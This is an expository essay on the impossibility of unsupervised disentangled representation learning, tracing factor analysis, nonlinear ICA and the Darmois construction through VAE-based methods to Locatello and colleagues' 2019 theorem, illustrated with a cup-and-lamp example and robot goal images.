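# The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement, and why learned visual representations are not neutral

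## Factors, encoders and nuisance

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to recover the separate quantities that produced raw data. For a photograph, these might include an object's position, the direction it faces and the strength of the lamp lighting it. Unsupervised methods aim to do this from the photographs alone, without labels. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) present a theorem, first published in 2019, showing that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data, because the photographs alone do not determine the quantities behind them. Statisticians had encountered a linear version of this problem decades earlier, in factor analysis. The problem now also matters in practice because some engineers specify a robot's task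 by giving it a picture of the finished job.

### The cup and the lamp

The usual model of how such data arise has two steps. First, a few underlying quantities, called *factors of variation*, take values that together form a list z. Then a *decoder* g turns that list into an image, x = g(z). (In independent component analysis, or ICA, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, g is called the mixing function.) Locatello and colleagues describe the same process with probabilities, drawing z from a distribution P(z) and then x from P(x|z), which allows for noise in the second step.

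A fixed camera photographs a cup on a table under a lamp. Only the cup's position along the table, p, and the lamp's brightness, b, change between photographs. So z = (p, b), and these two numbers determine a million pixels. The decoder is the physics of the room plus the camera, and it is not a simple function. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives a similar example of an image produced by light sources, shapes and surface materials together, in which shadows can create the appearance of an edge where no object has one. When the cup slides, its shadow moves too, and when the lamp dims, the cup, shadow and table all darken, so the two factors do not correspond to separate sets of pixels.

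An *encoder* is a function that goes in the opposite direction, turning an image into a list of numbers called the image's *code*, or *representation*. This vocabulary draws heavily on *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which introduced the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn an encoder and a decoder together. Its encoder returns a probability distribution over codes, and people usually use the mean as the representation. The learned decoder only has to reproduce the photographs from their codes, so it need not resemble the physics of the room.

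A code is *disentangled* when changing one factor changes only one coordinate. The code (p, b) is disentangled, and so are (b, p) and (3p, −b). The code with coordinates (p + b)/√2 and (p − b)/√2 is *entangled*, because sliding the cup changes both coordinates, and so does turning up the lamp. It still loses no information. Adding the two coordinates and dividing by √2, for example, recovers p exactly. This definition of disentanglement is informal, and Locatello and colleagues caution that no formal version is widely accepted. It also assumes a list of factors to check the coordinates against. Someone who took the two mixed quantities to be the real factors would call the mixed code disentangled and (p, b) entangled.

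### What photographs can settle

Whether the photographs could show that person to be wrong is a question of identifiability. A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data determines it, up to some stated set of harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Under the strict definition in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023), a model with parameter θ is identifiable if two different values of θ never produce the same distribution of observations. For example, we can learn a real coin's probability of heads from a long enough run of tosses. But suppose a computer simulates a coin by drawing a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. From these tosses we can learn only the ratio μ/σ, which is the same for infinitely many pairs of μ and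 σ. A better estimator would not help, because the problem lies in the model.

The same problem can arise with the cup and the lamp. Suppose that p and b are independent and follow bell curves, and that each is measured from its average in units of its typical spread. If each photograph is plotted as a dot, with p on one axis and b on the other, the dots form a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree turn. Someone could therefore claim that the true factors are the mixed ones, u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (p − b)/√2, and supply a decoder that undoes the turn and then applies g. This account generates the same photographs with the same frequencies, so collecting more photographs would not count against it.

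The turn is one *indeterminacy* of the model, meaning a change to the code that the data and the assumptions leave open. The word also covers the whole set of such changes. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) characterises that set exactly for models in which different factors always give different images. A change belongs to the set when it maps one permitted decoder to another and also maps one permitted distribution of factors to another. A rival can therefore be ruled out by restricting either the distributions or the decoders. For example, if the lamp is known to have only two settings, the cloud becomes a pair of stripes. The 45-degree turn is then ruled out because it tilts the stripes, and the tilted distribution is not permitted. Alternatively, one could leave the distribution alone and forbid the rival's decoder.

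Both moves bring in an *inductive bias*, which is anything other than the data that makes a learner favour one solution over another that fits equally well. It may be an explicit assumption, a penalty in the training objective or a feature of the network's architecture. Bengio and colleagues list several general ones, including the assumption that only a few factors change between consecutive moments. *Side information* is any data a learner receives besides single unlabelled images. For the cup and the lamp, it could be a video in which the cup slides while the lamp's brightness stays constant, a pair of photographs that differ only in brightness, a record of the dimmer's setting, or a log of commands sent to a robot arm. Side information rarely works without an inductive bias. The video, for example, separates position from brightness only if the learner already favours solutions in which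 only a few factors change at a time.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy argue that an indeterminacy is harmless for a given task if the task's output stays the same under every change that the model leaves open. The task then has a definite answer even though the code is not uniquely determined. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that independent components are identifiable only up to scaling, and that people do not usually count this as a problem. The scale does not matter for reading off the position of a cup, because a ruler in inches serves as well as one in centimetres, but it matters a great deal for measuring how far apart two codes lie.

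### Nuisance and purpose

A robot that places cups needs p. Brightness changes every pixel in its camera image but has no bearing on where the cup should go, so for this robot brightness is a *nuisance*, a factor irrelevant to its purpose. For a second robot that sets the lighting, b is the factor that matters and the cup is a nuisance. *Stage Light is Sequence²* (2026), for example, describes a system that learns to control stage lights, where the goal is a target distribution of hue and brightness.

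Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance relative to a task. Let y be the answer to the task. A random quantity n is a nuisance for y if it affects the image and is statistically independent of y. A code is *invariant* to n if it is independent of n, meaning that it contains no information about n. Achille and Soatto also prove that, for any task with discrete answers, the image can be written as a deterministic function of y and some nuisance n. Each such task therefore divides the same images into answer and nuisance in its own way.

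Their condition depends on the data as well as the purpose. If the photographer tended to turn the lamp up whenever the cup stood near the far edge, brightness would carry information about position. By the formula, brightness would then no longer be a nuisance, even though the owner of the cup robot cares about it no more than before.

Opinions differ on whether a good code should be free of nuisances. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reserves the word "factors" for sources of variation that matter to the task, and requires a disentangled code to be unaffected by the rest. A disentangled code for the cup robot would therefore contain no brightness. Bengio and colleagues had earlier distinguished invariance, which removes information, from disentangling, which preserves it. Since one can seldom say in advance which features will matter, or how many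 tasks a code will serve, they advised disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little as is practical. I think this is the better default, but it can still discard information that a task needs. When some information has to be discarded, they suggested starting with the directions of variation that are least represented in the training data. If the photographs come from a room where the lamp hardly ever changes, that rule removes brightness, which the cup robot can do without but the other robot needs.

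### Discarding and weighing

An encoder embodies two choices that people often confuse. One is what to discard, which determines the encoder's invariance. The other is how to weigh what it keeps, which determines its geometry, meaning the distances between codes. Four codes for the cup and the lamp show how independent these choices can be. The last two columns give the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the codes of two photographs, first when only the cup has moved by 3 units, then when only the lamp has changed by 1 unit.

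| Code | Keeps brightness | Disentangled | Cup moves by 3 | Lamp changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, b) | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| ((p + b)/√2, (p − b)/√2) | yes | no | 3 | 1 |
| (p, 10b) | yes | yes | 3 | 10 |
| (p) | no | trivially | 3 | 0 |

The first and third codes hold identical information, and both are disentangled, but the lamp's change is the smaller of the two differences in the first code and by far the larger in the third. The entangled code is a rotation of the first, so it has the same distances. Achille and Soatto note that any one-to-one recoding preserves sufficiency, minimality and invariance, so none of these properties can determine the geometry.

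*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect by the metric leverage of a direction in the code, defined as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random codes. The paper shows that this equals twice the variance along that direction, so a coordinate with little variance hardly affects the distance, however easy it is to read. Applying the paper's construction to the code (p, 10b), with independent Gaussian factors, gives a correlation of about 0.01 between the squared distance of two codes and the squared distance of the two cups, even though the first coordinate is the cup's position.

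The same thing happens in trained networks. Hu and colleagues examined LeWorldModel, which learns to predict how codes change under a robot's actions. The rank correlation between code distances and differences in the task's state was 0.00 on Cube, a task in which an arm moves a cube, and 0.13 on Push-T, an object-pushing task. Simple regression models could still recover most of the state from the codes. Adding a training loss that made the state even easier to recover left the correlation nearly unchanged.

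Accurate prediction does not determine the weights either. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, consider a model that predicts the next code perfectly. Stretching the code along one axis and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the predictions perfect. They prove that, for a given state and two goals that lie in different directions from it, two equally exact models can differ on which goal is nearer, by an arbitrarily large ratio. They add that distance between codes may still be a good guide in a particular case, but predictive accuracy cannot guarantee that it is.

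### Goals as pictures

A *goal image* is a picture of the desired state, and the *goal distance* is the distance between its code and the code of the present or predicted image. An agent given a goal image chooses actions that reduce this distance. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, writes the reward as the negative of the distance, times a constant. Engineers compare codes rather than pixels because, as *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) explains, large objects such as the robot's own arm dominate a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The distance between codes still depends on how much weight each dimension gets. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) includes these weights in its reward as a matrix that scales the dimensions of the code, and reports that equal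 weights, which are also a choice, worked better in practice. Suppose someone photographs the cup where it belongs, 3 units from where it stands now, when the lamp happens to be 1 unit dimmer. Under the code (p, b), moving the cup leaves a goal distance of 1 and dimming the lamp leaves 3, so an agent with time for one action moves the cup. Under (p, 10b), the distances are 10 and 3, so it dims the lamp. Under (p), the lamp does not affect the goal distance.

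What must somebody add to a set of images before a machine can recover the factors behind them, and how much does each kind of addition guarantee? Does the need to add something mean that every encoder contains a choice about what counts as nuisance, so that a goal given as an image or a code always depends on somebody's view of what matters?

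## What was known and what was hoped before 2019

### Factor analysis and the free rotation

Factor analysis models a set of measurements as weighted sums of hidden factors, plus noise. In matrix form, this is x = As + n, where x lists the measurements, s lists the factors, A holds the weights and n is the noise. The classical version assumes that the factors are uncorrelated and Gaussian (each follows a bell curve), with mean zero and variance one.

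We can simplify the example of the cup and the lamp by replacing the camera with two light sensors and ignoring the noise. Suppose the readings are x₁ = 2p + b and x₂ = p + 2b. Using the turned factors u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (p − b)/√2, we can write the same readings as x₁ = (3u + v)/√2 and x₂ = (3u − v)/√2. Each sensor responds mainly to one of the original factors, whereas u raises both readings equally and v raises one while lowering the other. Both descriptions give each reading a variance of 5 and the pair a covariance of 4. Since means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, the two descriptions assign the same probability to every possible set of readings.

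Any other angle works as well. A rotation by θ multiplies the factors by the matrix

R = ( cos θ  −sin θ ; sin θ  cos θ ),

and we can undo it by multiplying the weights by the transpose of R, because As = (ARᵀ)(Rs). The density of two standard Gaussian factors is exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)/2π. It depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Two sensors supply two variances and one covariance, but A has four entries, and the missing fourth number is the angle. With n factors and n measurements there are n² weights and only about n²/2 covariances, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out. They add that this need not matter to someone who only wants to reduce many measurements to a few dimensions, since the right subspace may still be unique. It does matter to anyone who wants to interpret the individual factors.

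### How non-Gaussian factors remove it

Linear independent component analysis also assumes weighted sums of independent factors, but it requires the factors to be non-Gaussian. Suppose that p and b are each spread evenly over the same interval, centered on zero. The dots representing photographs now fill a square instead of a round cloud, and a 45-degree turn makes the square a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, u takes its largest value and v must be zero. When u is zero, v can take any value across the diamond's full height. So u and v are uncorrelated but dependent, and the assumption of independence rules them out as the factors.

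For smooth densities, the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues give comes down to one equation when there are two factors. First transform the readings so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one, which leaves only a rotation unknown: s₁ = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ and s₂ = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ. Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are also independent, so that they could pass for the factors themselves. Their log density is then a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, and its mixed second derivative is zero. Writing ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the log densities of the true factors, this means that

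sin θ cos θ [ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

The equation holds if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the factors or flips their signs. Otherwise ℓ₁″ and ℓ₂″ must equal the same constant everywhere. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so the density is Gaussian. Any other rotation therefore satisfies the equation only if both factors are Gaussian. With more factors, the model stays identifiable as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) include this condition when they state the result in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*.

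Comon's 1994 paper made this result widely known in signal processing, although Darmois and Skitovich had proved it in the 1950s. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, traces the mathematics back to Cramér's 1936 work on the Gaussian distribution. He also proves a stronger version that allows for Gaussian noise in the measurements. It requires each factor to be "Gaussian-free", meaning that one cannot write it as the sum of Gaussian noise and an independent variable.

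The result also suggests a practical method. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so an algorithm can look for the weighted sums of the readings that are least Gaussian. ICA can use this method to separate the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones.

Even in this favourable case, the data do not determine the order, sign or scale of the factors. Practitioners usually fix the scale by setting each variance to one, which Hyvärinen and colleagues call a mere convention.

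### The Darmois construction

Bengio and colleagues doubted that a linear transformation could adequately describe how the independent factors of complex real data produce the observations. A photograph, for instance, is not a weighted sum of a cup's position and a lamp's brightness. The French statistician Georges Darmois had shown in 1952 why the natural next step fails. That step is to let the observations be x = f(s), where f is any smooth, invertible function of the factors s, while still assuming that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian.

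His construction starts from any two measurements x₁ and x₂ and produces two independent quantities:

1. Replace x₁ by its percentile, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). This is the cumulative distribution function of x₁ applied to x₁ itself. Whatever distribution x₁ had, y₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Collect all the data that share the same value of x₁, and replace x₂ by its percentile within that group, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).
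3. Compare the groups. In each of them, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowing x₁ therefore gives no help in predicting y₂, so y₂ is independent of x₁ and also of y₁.

The steps lose no information, because y₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and y₂ together determine x₂. Reversing them gives a decoder that turns independent factors into exactly the observed data. We can also stretch each coordinate afterwards to give it any distribution, including that of a true factor.

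Nothing in these steps refers to the true factors, and an example shows how far the output can be from them. Let p and b be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the readings be x₁ = p + b and x₂ = p − b. Linear ICA would recover p and b from these readings. The Darmois construction gives something else. When p + b is at most 1,

y₁ = (p + b)²/2 and y₂ = p/(p + b),

and similar formulas cover the other half of the square. The first coordinate measures the total of the two factors and the second measures the cup's share of it. At p = 0.2 and b = 0.2 the code is (0.08, 0.5). Sliding the cup to p = 0.6 changes it to (0.32, 0.75), so a change in one factor moves both coordinates. Yet y₁ and y₂ are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, exactly as p and b are. No test on the distribution of codes could tell the two pairs apart. The factors here are as non-Gaussian as anyone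 could ask, but that no longer helps once f can be any smooth function.

There are also many such outputs. Gresele and colleagues note that starting from x₂ instead of x₁ gives a different solution. We could also start with any function h(x₁, x₂) that varies smoothly with the readings and build a second quantity independent of it. Going by independence alone, one could then declare any observed variable an independent component, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as absurd. For the sensors, this would make the raw reading x₁ a "factor", although it mixes position with brightness. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction gives independent outputs even when the true factors depend on each other, so an independent code is not evidence that the images come from independent factors.

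### What Hyvärinen and Pajunen added

In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and explained how to construct families of them. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) sets out the method from their fuller 1999 paper, which extends the percentile construction to any number of variables. Given m independent quantities, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one further variable x, the next quantity is the percentile of x among cases that share the same values of the first m. This new quantity is independent of the first m, and repeating the step turns n measurements into n independent components. Applying a linear transformation to the data first generally gives a different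 set of components, and rescaling or reordering them does not recover the original set.

The textbook distinguishes finding some set of independent components from finding the sources that actually generated the data. This distinction was easy to miss while people worked only with linear mixtures, because if the sources are non-Gaussian, solving the first problem also solves the second. With nonlinear mixtures, a set of independent components can always be found, but it may be quite different from the true sources, and finding those takes further information.

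A calculation the textbook credits to Lin indicates how much information is missing. Near any point, a smooth nonlinear mixture is approximately linear, with a matrix A for that point. If A is the same everywhere, as in linear ICA, comparing the curvature of the log density at two points is enough to determine it. If A changes from point to point, n(n − 1)/2 numbers remain undetermined at each point, where n is the number of factors. With two factors, that is one number at every point, whereas factor analysis leaves one angle undetermined for the whole data set.

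The 1999 paper also showed that with two variables, and under some further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if f is a conformal map, a function that preserves angles locally. In *Publications*, an annotated list on his website, Hyvärinen says the paper shows that solutions are highly non-unique when the data have no temporal structure, and proposes an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity. The textbook describes another restriction that works, in which the sources mix linearly and each sensor then distorts its own reading. Under weak conditions, this leaves little more ambiguity than linear ICA does. It is a reasonable model of an imperfect sensor, but not of a camera, because light from different causes interacts before it reaches the lens.

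Researchers also tried to recover sources without a guarantee. In one simulation in the textbook, a randomly initialised neural network mixed eight sources into twenty noisy signals. Linear ICA recovered the sources with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.7 decibels. The researchers then fitted a neural decoder with Gaussian factors and used linear ICA to settle the remaining rotation, which raised the ratio to 13.2 decibels. Further training with non-Gaussian factors brought it to 17.3 decibels, at which the signal had about 54 times the power of the error. The theorem does not rule out this success, because the fitted decoder had nearly the same form as the network that mixed the signals, an inductive bias that suited the data. The textbook also describes an application of the method to thirty sensor signals from a pulp mill, where nobody knew the true sources. It reports only that the estimated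 sources might have a physical meaning, and that checking this would take more work.

### The case for learning factors from unlabelled data

Machine learning researchers took up the same problem for a different reason. They wanted features that would serve many tasks, and labels were expensive. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses the example of faces. Someone who wants to recognise expressions has no use for a person's identity, but identity may well account for most of the pixel differences between two photographs. A code that separates the two factors would be useful for recognising both expressions and people. The paper proposes learning such a code with a model based on a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine.

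Bengio and colleagues argued that engineers spent much of their effort designing features by hand, and that a method that found the underlying factors automatically would spare them much of that work. Tasks also share factors, so what a system learned for one task could help with the next. As evidence they cited two 2011 competitions in transfer learning (reusing what a system has learned in a new setting), both won by representation-learning methods. These wins show that unsupervised features can be useful, but features that predict very well can still be thoroughly entangled. Bengio and colleagues believed that the way to separate factors, such as objects and their shadows, was to learn from "vast quantities of unlabeled examples".

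They were less sure about how to train for it. They asked whether fitting a good model of the data would be enough, or whether training would also need general assumptions like those they had listed, and called the question "clearly open". Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already answered part of it by showing that, without restrictions on f, a perfect fit is compatible with infinitely many sets of independent factors. The review noted that the aims of ICA looked similar to its own, but left the field out for lack of space and referred readers to textbooks.

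### Variational autoencoders and their penalties

From about 2017, most attempts at unsupervised disentanglement built on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Let q(z|x) be the encoder's distribution over codes for an image x, and p(x|z) the decoder's distribution over images for a code z. The model also has a prior p(z), a fixed distribution that the codes should follow overall, and this is usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Training maximises the average, over all images, of

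E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation is over codes z drawn from q(z|x). The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reproduce the image. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are the same. The second term therefore charges for each image whose codes differ from the prior. Together the two terms give a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, so raising them usually makes the model fit the data better.

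An encoder that ignored its input could make the second term zero, but the decoder would then have nothing to work with. To reproduce the images, the encoder has to pay for some information about them. The methods that followed changed the price, or charged for something more specific. Locatello and colleagues set them out in a common notation:

| Method | Change to the VAE objective | Reasoning behind it |
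|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the KL term by β > 1 | A code with less capacity has to be more economical |
| AnnealedVAE | Replaces the KL term with γ·\|KL − C\| and slowly raises C from zero | The encoder can learn one factor at a time |
| FactorVAE | Subtracts γ times the total correlation | Only dependence between coordinates needs a penalty |
| β-TCVAE | Subtracts the same quantity, estimated differently | As for FactorVAE |
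| DIP-VAE | Subtracts λ times a distance between q(z) and p(z) | A disentangled model needs a disentangled prior |

Written out, the β-VAE objective that Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017 is

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Averaged over images, the KL term equals I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set, called the *aggregated posterior*. The first part is the mutual information, which measures how much the code reveals about the image. The second part measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from the prior. Raising β therefore pushes the coordinates towards independence, but it also makes the encoder discard information about the image.

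Kim and Mnih, who introduced FactorVAE in 2018, argued that disentanglement does not require this loss of information and that it is undesirable. Their method and β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues in the same year, leave the ordinary KL term in place and subtract a multiple of the *total correlation*,

TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) ⋯ q(z_d)).

Total correlation measures how much the actual distribution of codes differs from the one they would have if each coordinate kept its own distribution but were independent of the rest. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. It has no simple formula for a neural encoder, so the two methods estimate it. FactorVAE shuffles each coordinate separately across images, which breaks any dependence, and trains a second network to tell shuffled codes from real ones. The better this network does, the larger the total correlation. β-TCVAE uses a random-sampling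 estimate, which takes less computation but is biased.

DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, also constrains the overall distribution of codes. It pushes that distribution towards a prior with independent coordinates, whereas FactorVAE encourages only independence and does not constrain the distribution of each coordinate.

AnnealedVAE, from Burgess and colleagues, gradually raises C, which limits how much information the encoder can pass on. While C is small, the encoder should keep whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, and as C grows, it should add further factors one by one. The lamp changes every pixel and the cup changes only some, so brightness might well come first, even if the engineer is building the robot that places cups.

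### Why independence looked like enough

The penalties on dependence had a plausible rationale. Bengio and colleagues had observed that factors tend to vary independently of one another, whereas raw measurements are usually highly dependent. In the example of the two light sensors, the readings 2p + b and p + 2b have a correlation of 0.8 under the Gaussian model. The total correlation of two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.51 for the readings and zero for the true factors. A penalty on total correlation therefore favours (p, b) over the raw readings, and in linear ICA with non-Gaussian factors, independence is enough to find the true factors.

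However, the penalty is also zero for the rotated factors u and v. If the factors are non-Gaussian, the penalty excludes that rotation, but it is still zero for the code made of total and share. These codes keep all the information in the readings, so a flexible enough decoder reproduces the data equally well from any of them. The penalties were justified on the grounds that if the true factors are independent, a disentangled code has independent coordinates. Recovering the factors requires the converse, that a code with independent coordinates must be disentangled, and the Darmois construction had provided counterexamples to this since 1952.

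DIP-VAE's preference for a particular prior is not enough to identify the true factors, since stretching the coordinates of a Darmois code can make them match any prior with independent coordinates. The usual Gaussian prior makes the problem worse because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues remark, it brings the rotation problem of classical factor analysis back into VAEs, in addition to the problem specific to nonlinear models.

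Limiting capacity does not depend on independence alone, but it can still favor an entangled code, because the direction that reduces reconstruction error most need not be a true factor. In the Gaussian sensor example, the two readings have a total variance of 10. The factors p and b each account for 5, while the mixture u accounts for 9, so an encoder that can store only one number would do much better to store u. Learning one coordinate at a time would then produce the entangled code first. The method works only if the true factors happen to be the directions that reduce reconstruction error most.

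One reason these results did not discourage people more may be that the two fields had different aims. Locatello and colleagues write that the lack of identifiability results had been a main obstacle to using nonlinear ICA, and that this partly motivated machine learning researchers to look for alternatives. This suggests that some of them knew about the problem and hoped neural networks would get around it in practice. The hope was reasonable because a real VAE differs from the unrestricted model in the theorems. Its decoder is a network of limited size, its training procedure reaches some solutions more easily than others, and its encoder usually adds separate noise to each coordinate. Any of these could favour the true factors on a particular set of images. But the formulas for total correlation and the prior gave no reason to expect this, so if a VAE did separate position from brightness,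 the independence penalty alone could not explain it.

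## The 2019 impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that any independent factors behind a set of images can be replaced by other factors that have exactly the same distribution and explain the images equally well. Each of these other factors is a mixture of all the original ones. The theorem came before the experiments published with it. Locatello recalls in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) that the original plan was to find which inductive bias made the existing methods work, and then build a better method on it.

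### What the theorem states

Theorem 1 applies to any two or more factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that are independent and have a probability density, so that

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) ⋯ p(z_d).

A distribution of this form is a *factorised prior*. The theorem states that there are infinitely many functions f with three properties:

- f is a bijection from the set of possible factor values to itself, so it pairs each list of values with exactly one other list and leaves none out.
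- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u, so the new factors f(z) have the same distribution as the old ones.
- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j and almost every u, so a small change in any old factor changes every new one.

A function with the second property is a *measure-preserving map*. Such maps are easy to find, and many are harmless. If the cup's position p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, replacing p with 1 − p preserves its distribution and only changes which end of the table the position is measured from. The third property excludes harmless maps like this one. When it holds, Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) "completely entangled".

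### The proof

For Gaussian factors, a rotation already does the job, as factor analysts knew. The proof extends this to other distributions by converting the factors to Gaussian ones, mixing them, and converting them back:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, Fᵢ(zᵢ) = P(Zᵢ ≤ zᵢ). The results are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Darmois had to compute his second percentile within groups, but here the factors are independent from the start, so each one can be handled separately.
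2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each percentile, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This turns the 97.5th percentile, for instance, into 1.96. The results are independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply the list by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. Orthogonal means that AAᵀ is the identity matrix, so A preserves lengths and angles. The products are again standard normal and uncorrelated, and for jointly Gaussian variables this makes them independent.
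4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which gives each coordinate the distribution that the corresponding factor had at the start.

As a formula, with F and Φ applied coordinate by coordinate,

f(u) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(u)))).

Each step is reversible, so f is a bijection. The third property follows from the chain rule. Only step 3 combines different coordinates, and the other steps stretch or squeeze each coordinate separately, with a positive slope almost everywhere. So ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is Aᵢⱼ multiplied by positive numbers, and it is non-zero because Aᵢⱼ is.

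It remains to find a suitable matrix. Locatello and colleagues use a Householder matrix, A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length one. Multiplying by A reflects space in a mirror at right angles to v. They choose a number α between 0 and 0.5, set v₁ = √α, and make the other entries of v all equal to √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). The diagonal entries of A are 1 − 2vᵢ² and the off-diagonal entries are −2vᵢvⱼ, and none of these is zero. (The printed appendix gives the off-diagonal entries as −vᵢvⱼ, without the 2, and Locatello's thesis repeats the slip. It does not affect the proof, which needs only that the entries differ from zero.)

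With two factors and α = 0.2, the vector is v = (√0.2, √0.8) and the matrix is

A = ( 0.6  −0.8 ; −0.8  −0.6 ).

Each row has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the rows are at right angles, since −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. With the 2 missing, the off-diagonal entries would be −0.4 and the matrix would not be orthogonal. At α = 0 the matrix only flips the sign of the second factor, and at α = 0.5 it only swaps the factors and flips both signs. Every value in between mixes the factors and gives a different f, so the family is infinite.

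### One photograph followed through the map

Let the cup's position p and the lamp's brightness b be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Step 1 changes nothing. For a photograph with p = 0.9 and b = 0.5, Step 2 gives (1.282, 0). Multiplying by A gives (0.769, −1.025), and applying Φ gives the new factors (0.779, 0.153). The same calculation for three other photographs shows how the new factors change when only p or only b changes.

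| Cup p | Lamp b | First new factor | Second new factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.153 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.153 | 0.221 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.399 | 0.036 |

Moving the cup from 0.5 to 0.9 at medium brightness raises the first new factor by 0.279 and lowers the second by 0.347. Turning up the lamp with the cup in the middle lowers both factors. Yet the new factors are independent and evenly spread across the whole collection of photographs, just as p and b are.

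An ordinary rotation could not achieve this, because it would turn the square of possible values into a diamond. The map f bends the square so that it lands exactly on itself. Near the point (0.9, 0.5), the derivatives of f form the matrix

( 1.01  −0.60 ; −1.08  −0.35 ),

whose determinant is −1. So f preserves area there, as it must everywhere if an even spread is to stay even, and the minus sign reflects the mirror in step 3. Locatello and colleagues remark that the result is intuitive for Gaussian factors but holds equally for uniform ones.

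### Why more photographs do not help

Now compare two accounts of where the photographs come from. In one, nature draws z = (p, b) and the camera produces g(z). In the other, nature draws ẑ, which has the same distribution, and the camera produces g(f⁻¹(ẑ)). Since f⁻¹(ẑ) is distributed exactly like z, both accounts give every possible photograph the same probability. The argument also works if the camera adds noise, because

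∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz = ∫ p(x|ẑ) p(ẑ) dẑ,

where p(x|ẑ) is the distribution of images when z = f⁻¹(ẑ). The photograph with the cup at 0.9 and the lamp at 0.5 has the same pixels in both accounts. Only its label differs, (0.9, 0.5) in one and (0.779, 0.153) in the other.

An unsupervised method receives only photographs, so it returns the same encoder whichever account is true. If that encoder keeps both factors and is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to ẑ, and it is wrong if ẑ holds the true factors. More data would only improve the method's estimate of P(x), the distribution of photographs, which is the same in both accounts. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the most similar examples becomes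 reliable as the number of labelled examples grows without limit.

Random guessing does not solve the problem either. With two factors, the maps for any two different values of α give two sets of factors that are entangled with each other and with the originals, because one reflection followed by the other is a rotation by less than 90 degrees. So for any k, there are k accounts of the same photographs such that no encoder that keeps both factors is disentangled for more than one of them. For at least one of these accounts, a method that makes random choices has a probability of success of at most 1/k. Since k can be as large as we like, no unsupervised method can guarantee any fixed chance of success, however small, across all the accounts.

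### Why both the model and the data need a bias

Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement needs inductive biases in both the model and the data set. The model needs one so that training settles on a particular set of solutions, and the data set needs one so that those solutions match the process that produced the images.

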